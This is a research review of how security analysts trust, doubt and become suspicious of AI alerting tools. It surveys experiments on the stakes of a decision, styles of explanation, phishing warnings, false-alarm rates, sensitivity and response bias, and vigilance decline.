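The trust ratings do not show that order mattered more in the social media setting. The setting had no significant effect on trust (p = .12) and did not significantly change the combined effect of timing and severity (p = .58). When the researchers compared individual groups, they found significant differences only in the military setting, where trust was 0.85 points lower after a severe error at the end than after no error. The same difference in the social media setting was 0.55 points and not significant (p = .34).

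A severe error at the end probably reduced trust in both the military and social media settings. The 16 groups make 120 possible pairs, and the researchers used a strict correction for multiple comparisons. If it covered all 120 pairs, as their figures suggest, the p-value for social media was about .003 before correction. The two drops in trust differ by only 0.30 points, with a standard error of about 0.25, and the experiment was too small to show which setting had the larger drop.

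Participants rated the device just after the last image, so they remembered a late error best. A security team that surveys its analysts right after a damaging false alarm may record a loss of trust that fades by the next shift. Freel and colleagues also warn that someone could make a system look more reliable by putting its accurate outputs last, though they did not test this.

### Imagined drone missions

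A survey about drones provides the most direct evidence on whether high stakes raise suspicion. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), the final report of a project funded by the US Air Force, reprints two papers by Albayram and others. Both papers describe 296 online workers and give the same demographics, so they seem to report the same survey.

Participants imagined working with a drone that sometimes crashed, froze or dropped video frames. In the high-risk version, the drone searched for enemy targets on a battlefield where there might be civilians. In the medium-risk version, it searched for illegal immigrants at a border and might flag innocent citizens. In the low-risk version, it searched for whales and might find seals instead. Participants gave the following average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

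| Rating | Battlefield | Border | Whales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concern about communication errors | 5.46 | 5.42 | 4.76 |
| Concern about slow responses | 5.06 | 4.40 | 4.16 |
| Concern about hardware failures | 3.72 | 3.13 | 2.98 |
| Personal negative emotions, such as nervousness | 3.54 | 3.11 | 2.88 |
| Social negative emotions, such as resentment | 2.27 | 1.95 | 1.86 |
| Positive emotions | 3.53 | 3.61 | 3.71 |

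Risk level had a significant effect on every rating in the table except positive emotions. It did not affect concern about recent software updates, perhaps because updates suggest that someone has already fixed a problem.

The concern ratings show how much each piece of performance information would make participants think about a possible mistake, which resembles the cognitive activity in state suspicion. However, the battlefield group had to consider whether there were innocent civilians among the targets, while the whale group had to consider whether there were seals among the whales. The possible presence of civilians deserves more thought than that of seals, however well the drone works.

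Risk level had no significant effect on trust. It apparently also had no significant effect on how suspicious participants said they would be of the system, a rating that Albayram and others appear to analyse under the name "elevation". High stakes did lead people to expect more worry and more thought.

This is only weak evidence that stakes don't matter to suspicion, because it comes from one question about an imaginary system. The description also attributed the drone's problems to software bugs and hardware failures, which gave participants little reason to think that anyone meant harm. Participants had nothing to lose, and they reported the emotions they expected to feel rather than emotions they felt during a mission.

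Half the participants imagined being the drone's operator and half its system administrator, a rough proxy for different responsibilities. Their role had no significant effect on the emotions in the table, but operators rated information about software updates as more important than administrators did (5.18 against 4.71). The scenarios did not specify who would take the blame for a mistake, so the results provide little evidence about accountability.

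Albayram and others also cite earlier research in which people's feelings about a risk changed little when its probability changed. If this applies to analysts, telling them that a disaster has become much less likely may do little to calm them. A supervisor should not assume that analysts who remain anxious still think the disaster is likely.

### AI knowledge and difficult tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries using a national security scenario with no real losses for participants. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants identified ten aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was correct.

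People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers in about 20% of the rounds with AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while those who know more recognise its limits. The fall among people with the most background is less certain because few participants had that much. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86.

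These percentages include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If the AI was right half the time, it disagreed with participants in about half the rounds, however good they were at the task. In those rounds, participants therefore changed their answers about 40%, 50% and 32% of the time, roughly twice the overall percentages.

Participants followed AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the difficult rounds. But these rounds combined shorter time limits with less visible aircraft, and they always came after the easier ones, so the increase could come from time pressure, poor images or tiredness. People who had done well in practice changed their answers less often, probably because they were more confident in their own judgement.

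Every round was about military aircraft, so the survey can't show whether high stakes affected reliance. Horowitz and Kahn recommend comparing military and civilian scenarios. Freel and colleagues later did so, but they measured trust rather than whether people changed their answers. The 2026 experiment with the management consultant varied the consequences of a decision, but it used a business setting and didn't show participants any advice.

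### Predictions for a security operations centre

Analysts will probably worry more about alerts that concern important systems and think more about signs that the tool is malfunctioning. But there is little reason to expect higher stakes alone to make them suspect deception. They are more likely to suspect it if they can see why someone would want to mislead them. An overheating alarm in a major data centre and an alert about the log server may both involve large losses, but an intruder has a more obvious reason to forge the second.

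When the stakes are high, some analysts may prefer a human opinion if they can easily consult a colleague. But analysts who have only a few seconds to accept or reject a recommendation may well accept it despite their doubts, especially when the evidence is hard to interpret. This tendency would make a forged alert about an important system particularly dangerous.

These predictions are tentative, since none of the studies of stakes tested working analysts and the only real losses were small. A team can test them in an exercise with two kinds of alert, one about an important server and one about a test machine. Half of each kind would lack a field that the tool normally fills in. The team would keep the time limit and the penalties for mistakes the same, and record each analyst's first action and separate scores for perceived malintent, uncertainty and cognitive activity. If alerts about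 the important server raise only cognitive activity, the analysts are being careful rather than suspicious. If they raise perceived malintent mainly when the field is missing, high stakes are strengthening the effect of a suspicious cue.

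## When explanations raise suspicion

An analyst who is unsure about the log-server alert will probably look for an explanation, which is information an AI system shows about why it gave an alert or recommendation. Designers often add explanations to increase trust, but an explanation also gives the analyst something new to check and perhaps doubt.

An explanation should change the analyst's mind only if it appears much more often with true alerts than with false ones, or the reverse. At the company, 8% of alerts are true. Suppose the tool's reason is that the server contacted a newly registered domain. If that reason appears with 80% of true alerts and 60% of false ones, it raises the chance of a real threat only to about 10%. If it appeared with only 5% of false ones, the chance would rise to about 58%. A reason that appears much more often with false alerts than with true ones is also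 useful, because the analyst can close the alert with more confidence.

Analysts rarely know these rates, so they judge an explanation by whether it makes sense. That may be enough to catch an ordinary mistake, but an intruder who controls the tool can also control its explanations. An analyst who suspects an intruder should find an explanation reassuring only if it points to evidence in a separate system.

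### Five ways to explain one alert

Suppose the tool gives each domain a score from 0 to 1 and sends an alert when the score is above 0.50. The log server has contacted a domain that scores 0.75.

| Form of explanation | What the analyst might see |
| --- | --- |
| List of influential features | Starting score 0.10; registered three days ago +0.31; random-looking name +0.22; no earlier contact from this network +0.18; valid security certificate −0.06 |
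| Confidence score | "75% likely to be malicious" |
| Counterfactual | "If the domain were a year old, there would have been no alert." |
| Written reason | "The log server is sending data to a three-day-old domain. Attackers often use new domains to collect stolen data." |
| Conversation | The analyst asks whether other machines have contacted the domain, and the reply is that none has. |

SHAP, a widely used method, lists each feature's contribution to the final score, and the contributions add up to that score. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) checked whether such lists reflect how their model works. They replaced the values of the most influential features with others from the training data and measured how far the predicted probability fell. A large fall shows that the model depends on those features,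 but it does not show that the model is right to depend on them.

An explanation can also repeat what the analyst already knows. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes how eight methods would explain an alert about a failed login. All eight highlight the username "admin", which anyone can see in the log entry.

A confidence score may not be the chance that the alert is true. If developers train a model on equal numbers of malicious and harmless domains, a score of 75% means that the evidence triples the odds of a threat. If only one domain in 10,000 on the real network is malicious, the same evidence raises the chance of a threat from 0.01% to about 0.03%. An analyst who keeps seeing "75%" on false alerts has good reason to distrust the score, even though nobody has tampered with the tool.

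A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result. In this example, if the domain were a year old, the score would not include the 0.31 for being new and would be 0.44. The analyst learns that the registration date is worth checking, but also that an attacker could have avoided the alert by using an older domain.

The written reason is easier to read than the list, but it leaves out the valid certificate, which counted slightly against the alert. In a conversation, the analyst can ask about whatever is missing. Nguyen and colleagues built a system in which a language model matches the user's question to one of several explanation methods, runs that method and summarises the result.

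### Lower trust among people with security knowledge

*You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with 139 people who had security knowledge and whose task was to block malicious domains with help from an AI. The study compared separate groups of participants on trust, usability, perceived task load and how well they performed together with the AI.

Participants reported lower trust after working with the AI that gave explanations. Their perceived task load did not rise, and their performance did not improve. Roch and colleagues infer from participants' comments that people with security knowledge apply their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's boundary between malicious and harmless may make a case seem more ambiguous. The loss of trust is awkward for designers because security practitioners are among those who ask for explanations.

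The explanations may have changed participants' decisions even though accuracy didn't improve. If they led participants to reject five wrong recommendations and five right ones, accuracy would stay the same. Participants may also have trusted the AI less but followed it anyway, as the paper's title suggests. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. With two equal groups, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

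Whether the lower trust was good depends on how accurate the AI was and which of its recommendations people came to doubt, and the abstract reports neither. If participants initially expected the AI to be right 95% of the time, the explanations corrected a mistaken belief if it was actually right 75% of the time, but made their expectation less accurate if it was right 99% of the time.

### Phishing warnings

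Explanations have had better results in warnings for the general public about phishing, in which attackers use fake emails or websites to steal information. *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments. In one, with 150 people, browser warnings that gave reasons were clearer and more effective than ordinary ones. In the other, reasons helped people understand the threat in an email, and also made them less likely to click on the link when the warning appeared after they had opened the email.

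In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025) tested whether people learn from such warnings. They showed 150 American adults four phishing websites. Half the participants saw a generic warning with each site, and the other half saw one that listed the suspicious features and marked them on a screenshot. Everyone then judged eight new websites, four phishing and four genuine, without warnings.

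People who had seen the warnings with explanations judged an average of 6.4 of the eight sites correctly, compared with about five in the other group. They were better at spotting phishing sites, but the difference for genuine sites was not statistically significant (p = .055). They were also more confident and rated the warnings as more helpful (4.64 against 3.09 out of 5).

The benefit was largest for people who scored low on a test of security knowledge and habits. They averaged 5.0 correct answers after generic warnings and 6.8 after explained ones. People with high scores did about equally well in both groups, with averages of 7.3 and 7.5.

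Cau and colleagues compared styles of explanation in a larger experiment with 750 people, who thought they were trying out a new email program. Of the 14 emails participants could open, two phishing emails and one genuine email contained links that triggered a warning, so one warning was a false alarm. Some warnings pointed to a suspicious feature, such as an unusual web address, while others described what a safe email would have looked like. Every warning contained an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation is better than none.

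| Link | Clicked through after feature-based warning | Clicked through after counterfactual warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Genuine | 14.1% | 10.0% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Cau and colleagues write in their abstract that counterfactuals reduced false positives, but their figures show the opposite. People clicked through to the genuine site less often after counterfactual warnings, and Cau and colleagues treat clicking through as the better response because the warning about that site was wrong.

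The false alarm also shows why trust in a warning is a poor measure of success. In one of the five versions, people who trusted the warning more were less likely to open the genuine link. An explanation that increased their trust could have made that mistake more common.

### Whether expertise accounts for the difference

Explanations may reassure novices and worry experts. A novice who reads that a web address contains a foreign letter learns something, while an expert may already have noticed the letter and wonder why the tool missed something more important.

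The phishing results support this only in part. High scorers averaged more than seven correct answers in both groups, so even a perfect score would have raised their average by less than one website, while low scorers could have gained three. The test was therefore too easy to show what explanations can do for experts. There were also only 26 high scorers.

The knowledge test may not have measured the relevant expertise either. The published averages imply that people with middling scores judged about six sites correctly after explained warnings and fewer than five after generic ones. Explanations still seem to have helped them, but they did worse than people with low scores after both kinds of warning, which makes the test a weak basis for claims about expertise.

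The tasks also differed. Saha Roy and colleagues used warnings with explanations to teach people, then tested them without the warnings. Roch and colleagues asked people to work with the AI and rate it. An expert could learn from an explanation and also come to think less of the tool that gave it.

Another difference is that Saha Roy and colleagues showed only true warnings. Participants never had to decide whether a plausible reason supported a false alert, so high confidence in the warnings was justified. The researchers also write of increased trust, but they measured helpfulness and confidence without using a trust questionnaire. Someone can find a warning helpful without trusting the system to be right next time.

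Expertise may still matter, but these studies can't separate it from the task, the quality of the warnings and the measure of trust. To separate these factors, researchers could give novices and experts the same domains to block, with and without explanations, and include false alerts. If expertise is the cause, explanations should raise novices' trust and lower experts' trust. If both groups lose trust, a more likely cause is that the explanations were poor or revealed real weaknesses in the AI.

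### What analysts say they want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants generally said they wanted to know the reason for an alert and preferred detailed context to a bare result. They were willing to accept explained alerts even from a less accurate AI, if the explanations seemed relevant and were backed by evidence.

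This willingness could lead to more mistakes. Suppose one tool gives no reasons and is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 alerts, while another gives good reasons and is wrong about 200. The second tool is better only if its explanations help analysts catch more than half of its mistakes without rejecting correct alerts. Explanations that make wrong alerts more convincing cause analysts to catch fewer mistakes.

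The survey and interviews don't necessarily contradict the experiment by Roch and colleagues, because people can want explanations but dislike the ones they get. Rastogi and colleagues argue that the right amount of detail depends on the person's role. A junior analyst sorting alerts may need a short summary, while a senior one hunting for hidden intruders may want to see how the model reached its result. The researchers use "explanation friction" to mean a mismatch between an explanation and the user's expertise or the urgency of the situation. They suggest looking for slow alert handling, repeated requests for clarification and signs of confusion, but suspicion could cause all of these too.

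Singh and Mulgund (2025) interviewed 12 people, including threat analysts and heads of security, for *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* ("infobesity" means information overload). They found that AI tools had replaced some of the work of reading alerts with the work of reading and verifying the tools' reasons, which they call explanation load. Interviewees deferred to the AI at some times and were sceptical of it at others. When they overrode it, they considered whether they could defend the decision later.

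*AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a later University at Buffalo School of Management account of Singh's research, gives the number of interviews as 32. Confidence tended to rise after visible successes and fall after errors. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* describes a less flexible pattern, in which early failures lead to resistance that persists after the tool improves. In either case, an analyst's reaction to an explanation may depend as much on the tool's recent performance as on the explanation itself.

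Analysts' concern about defending their decisions also makes overrides hard to interpret. An analyst might think an explanation is weak but follow the recommendation because an auditor would ask why they hadn't. Another might find the explanation convincing but override the recommendation because nobody could explain the model to a regulator.

In an earlier pilot study, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States added explanation tools to analysts' work software and recorded what the analysts did. The analysts made little use of the explanations, and their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers concluded that designers need to consider analysts' workflows, surroundings and propensity to trust explanations. The pilot predates today's conversational tools, but it is a useful check on laboratory studies, where participants may read explanations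 mainly because the task gives them a reason to.

### Comparing styles of explanation

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four explanation styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar and let participants open a written reason.

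| Measure | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert (seconds) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Counterfactual and hybrid explanations led to more correct decisions than confidence scores or written reasons alone, but counterfactuals took the most effort. The difference in accuracy between the hybrid and counterfactual styles was about four of the 96 decisions made with each, which was not statistically significant.

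The trust scores come from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system. Rajhans calls them "trust calibration", but calibration would require comparing trust with the AI's accuracy, which the paper does not report. The study had no group without explanations, so the lowest score, 54.2, could be higher or lower than trust in an unexplained alert. The study is also small, and Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

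The comments suggest how experience might matter. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, while several practitioners hesitated to trust unstructured prose. One participant valued counterfactuals as a way to test whether the AI's logic matched their own. In the experiment by Roch and colleagues, the same comparison may have reduced trust. Showing analysts how an AI reaches its results could therefore raise or lower their trust, depending on whether they agree with its reasoning.

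### Conversation and dashboards

Written answers can be persuasive even when they are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by asking 57 people with some experience of AI or machine learning to check the same 20 verdicts from a system that detects attacks on drones. The researchers chose 14 correct verdicts and six wrong ones. Confidence scores were high for some wrong verdicts and low for some correct ones, so participants could not rely on the scores alone.

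One group saw only the verdicts. A second had a dashboard with feature lists, counterfactuals and other charts. A third could ask questions about the same evidence in a conversation with a language model. Participants made one decision before using the explanations and another afterwards.

| Average share | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
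| Corrected a wrong first answer when the system was right | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept a correct first answer when the system was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Decided correctly | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but accepting every verdict without reading anything would have given an accuracy of 0.70. The dashboard group exceeded that by less than 0.05, and the conversation group barely exceeded it. People without explanations scored below it.

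When participants were right and the system was wrong, those in the conversation group usually abandoned their correct answer (third row of the table). Assuming participants either accepted or rejected each verdict, the averages imply that both groups accepted about 93% of the correct verdicts, but that the conversation group accepted about 80% of the wrong ones, compared with 70% for the dashboard group. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent written answer makes uncertainty less noticeable.

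The evidence that conversation is worse than a dashboard is weak. Each group had only 19 people, and the reported tests compare all three groups at once. Individuals varied enough that the difference between 0.29 and 0.11 could be due to chance.

Trust ratings barely differed, at 4.23 for the conversation and 4.20 for the dashboard. A manager could not tell from these ratings alone that one group was giving up more of its correct answers. Ratings of understanding were also close, at 3.78 and 3.68, although He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju had found a clearer advantage for conversation in an earlier comparison.

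An experiment outside security suggests why explanations can make people both more critical and more trusting. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI. Some also saw lists of the features that influenced the AI's advice. This transparency was directly associated with following wrong advice less often. But it also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and their sense that the AI was responsible for the result, and both were associated with following wrong advice more often.

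Analysts may mainly experience the first effect if they have strong criteria of their own, and the second if they have little else to go on. This would fit the lower trust that Roch and colleagues found, but nobody has tested it with the same task and explanations.

### How an explanation can create doubt

An explanation may conflict with the analyst's own criteria. The suspicious domain scored 0.22 for its random-looking name, but the analyst may know that the company's backup provider gives all its domains such names. In that case, the tool has counted something harmless as evidence of an attack, and the analyst may wonder how many other alerts contain the same mistake. The comments Roch and colleagues collected support this mechanism most directly. A bad explanation does not prove that the alert is false, because the alert could still be true for another reason.

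A counterfactual explanation may also reveal a weak boundary between malicious and harmless. If it shows that the alert would not have appeared had the domain been one day older, the analyst may reasonably regard the case as borderline, which would not be obvious from the alert alone. But a boundary that looks arbitrary for one domain may work well across thousands, so the analyst should doubt this alert more without assuming that the whole tool is bad.

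Some explanations omit evidence that the analyst expects. An analyst investigating possible theft from the log server would want to know how much data it sent, but none of the five explanations in the example includes this unless the analyst asks. The omission may simply reflect the tool's design. PhishXplain, the warning system built by Saha Roy and colleagues, produced explanations for 94% of the phishing websites that a browser had flagged. It had nothing to highlight on sites with no visible signs of fraud.

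Errors in the reasons have a similar effect. In a sample of 500 PhishXplain warnings, all about websites that were real threats, 52 of 1,368 reasons were incorrect, so up to about one warning in ten contained a mistake. An expert who notices such a mistake may doubt a true warning, though a novice may miss it. When Cau and colleagues tested language models for their warnings, one generated the false claim that ".com" is typical of "other types of companies" than Amazon. They left that model out of the experiment, but a security tool in actual use could produce a similar error.

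A missing explanation can occasionally be useful. Cau and colleagues also excluded a model because they could not get it to produce a reason for flagging the genuine email. A user who saw that the system could not produce a reason would have had a good clue that the warning was false.

Explanations can also add work. Singh and Mulgund's interviewees described this burden, and Rajhans's participants rated counterfactuals as the most demanding style of explanation. Roch and colleagues found no increase in task load, so added work probably does not explain the lower trust in their experiment. Rajhans's participants spent about seven seconds per alert inspecting counterfactuals. At that rate, reading explanations for all 1,090 of the company's daily alerts would take about two hours. Checking every alert would take 270 hours, so reading the explanations is worthwhile if it helps analysts choose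 which alerts to check.

These mechanisms don't all lead to suspicion. An analyst who thinks the tool uses poor criteria may come to distrust it, and one who is tired of reading reasons may ignore them. Suspicion is more likely if the tool normally reports how much data a server has sent but leaves out the figure for the log server, an omission that would help an intruder.

### Suspecting the explanation itself

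These experiments measured trust, confidence, helpfulness, perceived risk, workload and decisions, but their listed outcomes do not include perceived malintent. Singh and colleagues, who tested the ContextBuddy assistant, used a trust questionnaire to ask participants whether the AI was dependable, reliable and familiar, but not whether someone might be using it to mislead them.

The closest evidence comes from the phishing experiment by Cau and colleagues, in which one participant, asked about their first reaction, wrote of being "a bit worried if this is not a real warning". This concern is sensible because attackers can fake warnings as well as emails. The researchers put the comment in the same category as one from someone who thought the warning was a false alarm. Only the first comment was about a possible attacker, so a count of people who distrusted the warnings cannot show how many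 were suspicious.

Researchers could separate uncertainty from perceived malintent by giving analysts the same alert with a sound explanation, one with an obvious technical error, or one that steers them away from an independent record of the traffic. They would then score each component of suspicion separately. The technical error should mainly increase uncertainty. The explanation that steers analysts away from the record should also increase perceived malintent, because an intruder would have a reason to write it.

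A careful intruder would avoid both kinds of mistake. After watching the team, the intruder could write an explanation that matched the analysts' criteria, mentioned the evidence they usually look for and gave a believable reason to disconnect the log server. The analysts would have the least reason to doubt that explanation, so they cannot rely on how convincing an explanation seems to judge whether the company still controls the tool.

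## How suspicion changes performance in security work

A suspicious analyst may notice that an intruder has forged an alert from a log server. They may also waste hours investigating a harmless backup service that nobody announced, or dismiss a genuine alert as a trick. To find out whether suspicion helps, a team needs alerts whose true cause it already knows, so that it can count correct and incorrect decisions.

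### Sensitivity and response bias

Suspicion could improve an analyst's sensitivity, which is how well they tell real threats from harmless events. It could also shift their response bias, which is how readily they call an event a threat.

Suppose an analyst judges 100 true alerts and 100 false ones, and escalates to a senior colleague any that seem true. The first row of the table shows the analyst's decisions before the analyst becomes suspicious. The other rows show two possible effects of suspicion.

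| Analyst | True alerts escalated | False alerts escalated | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Response bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 84 | 50 | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Rejects more alerts | 50 | 16 | 67% | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Tells alerts apart better | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |

The last two columns use z-scores, which express a share as a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. A share of 84% has a z-score of about 1, 50% has a z-score of 0, and 16% has one of about −1. If H is the share of true alerts that the analyst escalates and F is the share of false ones, then:

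sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A positive bias means the analyst is reluctant to escalate. In the second row, the analyst avoids 34 needless escalations but misses 34 more threats, and is no better at telling real threats from false alarms.

A manager who looked only at the precision of this analyst's escalations would think the analyst had improved, because precision rises from 63% to 76%. The share of correct decisions can be just as misleading when most alerts are false. At the company, where about 90 of 1,090 daily alerts are true, the same change would raise the share of correct decisions from 53% to 81%, but it would also raise the number of missed threats from about 14 to 45 a day. If each missed threat cost $5,000, the change would save money only if each escalation cost more than about $413.

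Suspicion could push response bias in either direction. An analyst who thinks someone forged the log-server alert might reject it, believing the reported theft isn't real, or escalate it, because a forged alert is evidence of an intruder. Researchers should therefore ask analysts separately whether the reported threat is real and whether someone has tampered with the alert.

### Time and extra checks

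A more suspicious analyst may make better decisions but find fewer threats, because each alert takes longer to judge. Suppose one alert in ten is true. An analyst who spends four minutes on each alert judges 120 in an eight-hour shift, of which 12 are true, and catches 70% of those, or about eight threats. A more suspicious analyst who spends six minutes on each alert judges only 80, of which eight are true, and catches 90% of those, or about seven threats.

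Extra checks are useful only if they improve decisions. To test this, a team can ask an analyst for a provisional decision before each check and a final one afterwards. If 50 extra checks change five decisions, three of them from right to wrong, the analyst would have done better without the checks.

### Comparing 50% and 86% false alarms

It can be hard to tell whether people's behaviour has changed or only the mix of alerts they see. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* illustrates this difficulty. The researchers recruited 52 volunteers at a US university through computing mailing lists, the university's IT security office and two computer security courses, and had them play the part of a junior analyst. They left one person who failed an attention check out of the analysis.

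Each alarm concerned an account used in two cities within a suspiciously short time. A guide helped participants judge whether there was an innocent reason, such as a virtual private network, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else. One group judged 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, and the other judged 7 true and 43 false. Nobody told participants how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

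| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True alarms escalated (average) | 78% | 69% |
| Precision of escalations (average) | 80% | 42% |
| Precision of escalations (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions (average) | 75% | 76% |
| Average time per alarm (seconds) | 15.6 | 21.4 |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of true alarms escalated was not (p = .098). The researchers call this share "sensitivity", although it leaves out how people responded to false alarms.

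The large fall in precision could have happened without any change in behaviour. An analyst who always escalates 80% of true alarms and 30% of false ones would escalate, on average, 20 true alarms and 7.5 false ones in the first group, a precision of 73%. In the second group, the same analyst would escalate 5.6 true alarms and 12.9 false ones, a precision of 30%.

Comparing the share of false alarms that each group escalated would show whether behaviour changed. The researchers do not report this share, but their averages for true alarms escalated and correct decisions imply roughly 28% in the first group and 23% in the second. Using average precision instead gives about 20% and 16%. Both methods are approximate, because averages of individual percentages can't be combined exactly. Still, both suggest that people who saw more false alarms were no more likely to escalate any particular one.

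The second group probably escalated more false alarms mainly because it saw 43 of them, compared with 25 in the first group. The researchers offer a different explanation, based partly on a participant who escalated doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". The remark clearly describes response bias, but people in the first group may have thought the same way.

The difference in time has a similar problem. If everyone spent about 24 seconds on a false alarm and 8 seconds on a true one, the second group would take longer simply because it saw more false alarms. A threefold difference seems large, so people in the second group may also have become slower. The researchers say someone needs to compare the times for true and false alarms, and they have published the data.

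The experiment could also have missed a real effect on threat detection. With only seven true alarms, a single mistake lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points.

The researchers describe an earlier experiment by Dutt and others that avoided the base-rate problem by giving everyone the same final test, in which 32% of alarms were true. Some participants had trained on alarms that were true 52% of the time, and others on alarms that were true 12% of the time. Those who had seen more true alarms in training caught more threats and wrongly flagged fewer harmless events. This is better evidence that a long run of false alarms can reduce sensitivity, perhaps because people see too few real threats to learn what they look like.

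Neither experiment, as the researchers describe it, measured suspicion. The 2023 paper also excluded "I don't know" answers, but there were only 25 among 2,704 decisions, so excluding them hardly affected the results. In a study of suspicion, however, excluding these answers could remove the people of most interest, since a suspicious analyst has not yet decided what to believe.

### Right decisions with poor reasons

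Analysts can make the right decision without knowing why it is right. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts 30 minutes for six cases and asked them to write down their reasons. The analysts could use their usual tools but not AI, which their security operations centre did not use. They were right 83% of the time. Three reviewers then judged whether each answer showed an understanding of the cause or would be useful to another analyst.

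| Case | True or false | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations (of 12) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled security scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network activity | False | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection test | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on a Wi-Fi network | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | True | 10 | 4 |

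Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct. The table shows a total of 23 correct explanations, although the researchers' summary gives 22. Either way, fewer than four in ten correct decisions came with a correct explanation.

Analysts correctly judged 79% of the true alarms and 85% of the false ones, so their overall accuracy did not come from calling everything harmless. The researchers count the Windows case as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true one because that machine should never have run the test.

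The developer case shows the largest gap between making the right decision and being able to explain it. Eleven analysts recognised the alert as a false alarm, but only one explained why. Some said that the activity felt normal. Relying on that feeling may work well for routine alerts, but an intruder who knew what felt normal could imitate it. An analyst who knew the reason, a firewall rule for developers, could check whether the rule applied.

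Moosmann and colleagues point out that some analysts who gave poor explanations may have understood the cause but written it down badly, and most analysts felt short of time. The reviewers also set a high standard. For example, they rejected answers that only repeated that the security software had identified a file as malicious.

The three analysts who did best compared several fields in the logs, checked them against a database of the company's machines and looked for related events. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted good explanations. One of the three weakest performers was very confident, finished in 18 minutes and did not look at details such as network addresses.

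The best analysts in the study had habits that resemble those expected of a suspicious person, but the study did not measure suspicion. These analysts may just have been thorough, without thinking that anyone had tampered with the alarms.

Analysts also often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the database. Missing information is thought to be one cause of suspicion, so an analyst might become suspicious of an alert that seems incomplete only because they have not found the right field.

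### Fatigue and lapses of attention

An analyst who misses threats late in a shift may be tired rather than too suspicious or too trusting. Vigilance is the ability to watch for rare events over a long period, and psychologists call its decline over time the vigilance decrement.

In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) tested 24 people at a US Air Force base for 40 minutes. Participants watched a changing list of network addresses and port numbers and pressed a key when a new entry matched one already in the same column. The display updated eight or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match.

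On average, participants detected about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last. They detected 89% when the display updated slowly and 66% when it updated quickly. The hardest version combined fast updates with rare matches. The six people who did it detected 29 of 48 matches in the first ten minutes and 21 of 48 in the last.

Participants pressed the key less than 1% of the time when there was no match, so the researchers did not analyse these mistakes further. It is therefore unclear whether people became worse at recognising matches or only more reluctant to respond. For example, if false responses had fallen from 0.9% to 0.3% while detections fell from 80% to 69%, sensitivity would have stayed at about 3.2, and the whole decline in detections would have come from a change in response bias.

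Sawyer and colleagues suggest limiting similar work to 30 minutes at a time. Analysts who investigate alerts have more varied work than people searching for matching numbers and can often set their own pace, so their performance may not decline over the same period. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) report in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* that detection can start to fall in under 20 minutes. But they found only three simulated tasks designed to study vigilance in cyber security, all connected with the US Air Force, and consider all three outdated.

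Sawyer and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit the vigilance decrement through a "prevalence denial attack", flooding a network with events that set off alerts but that people can easily recognise as harmless. Real threats then make up a smaller share of what analysts see, and analysts may miss more of them. The experiment did not simulate such an attack, but it supports the idea that people miss more signals when signals are rare and events arrive quickly.

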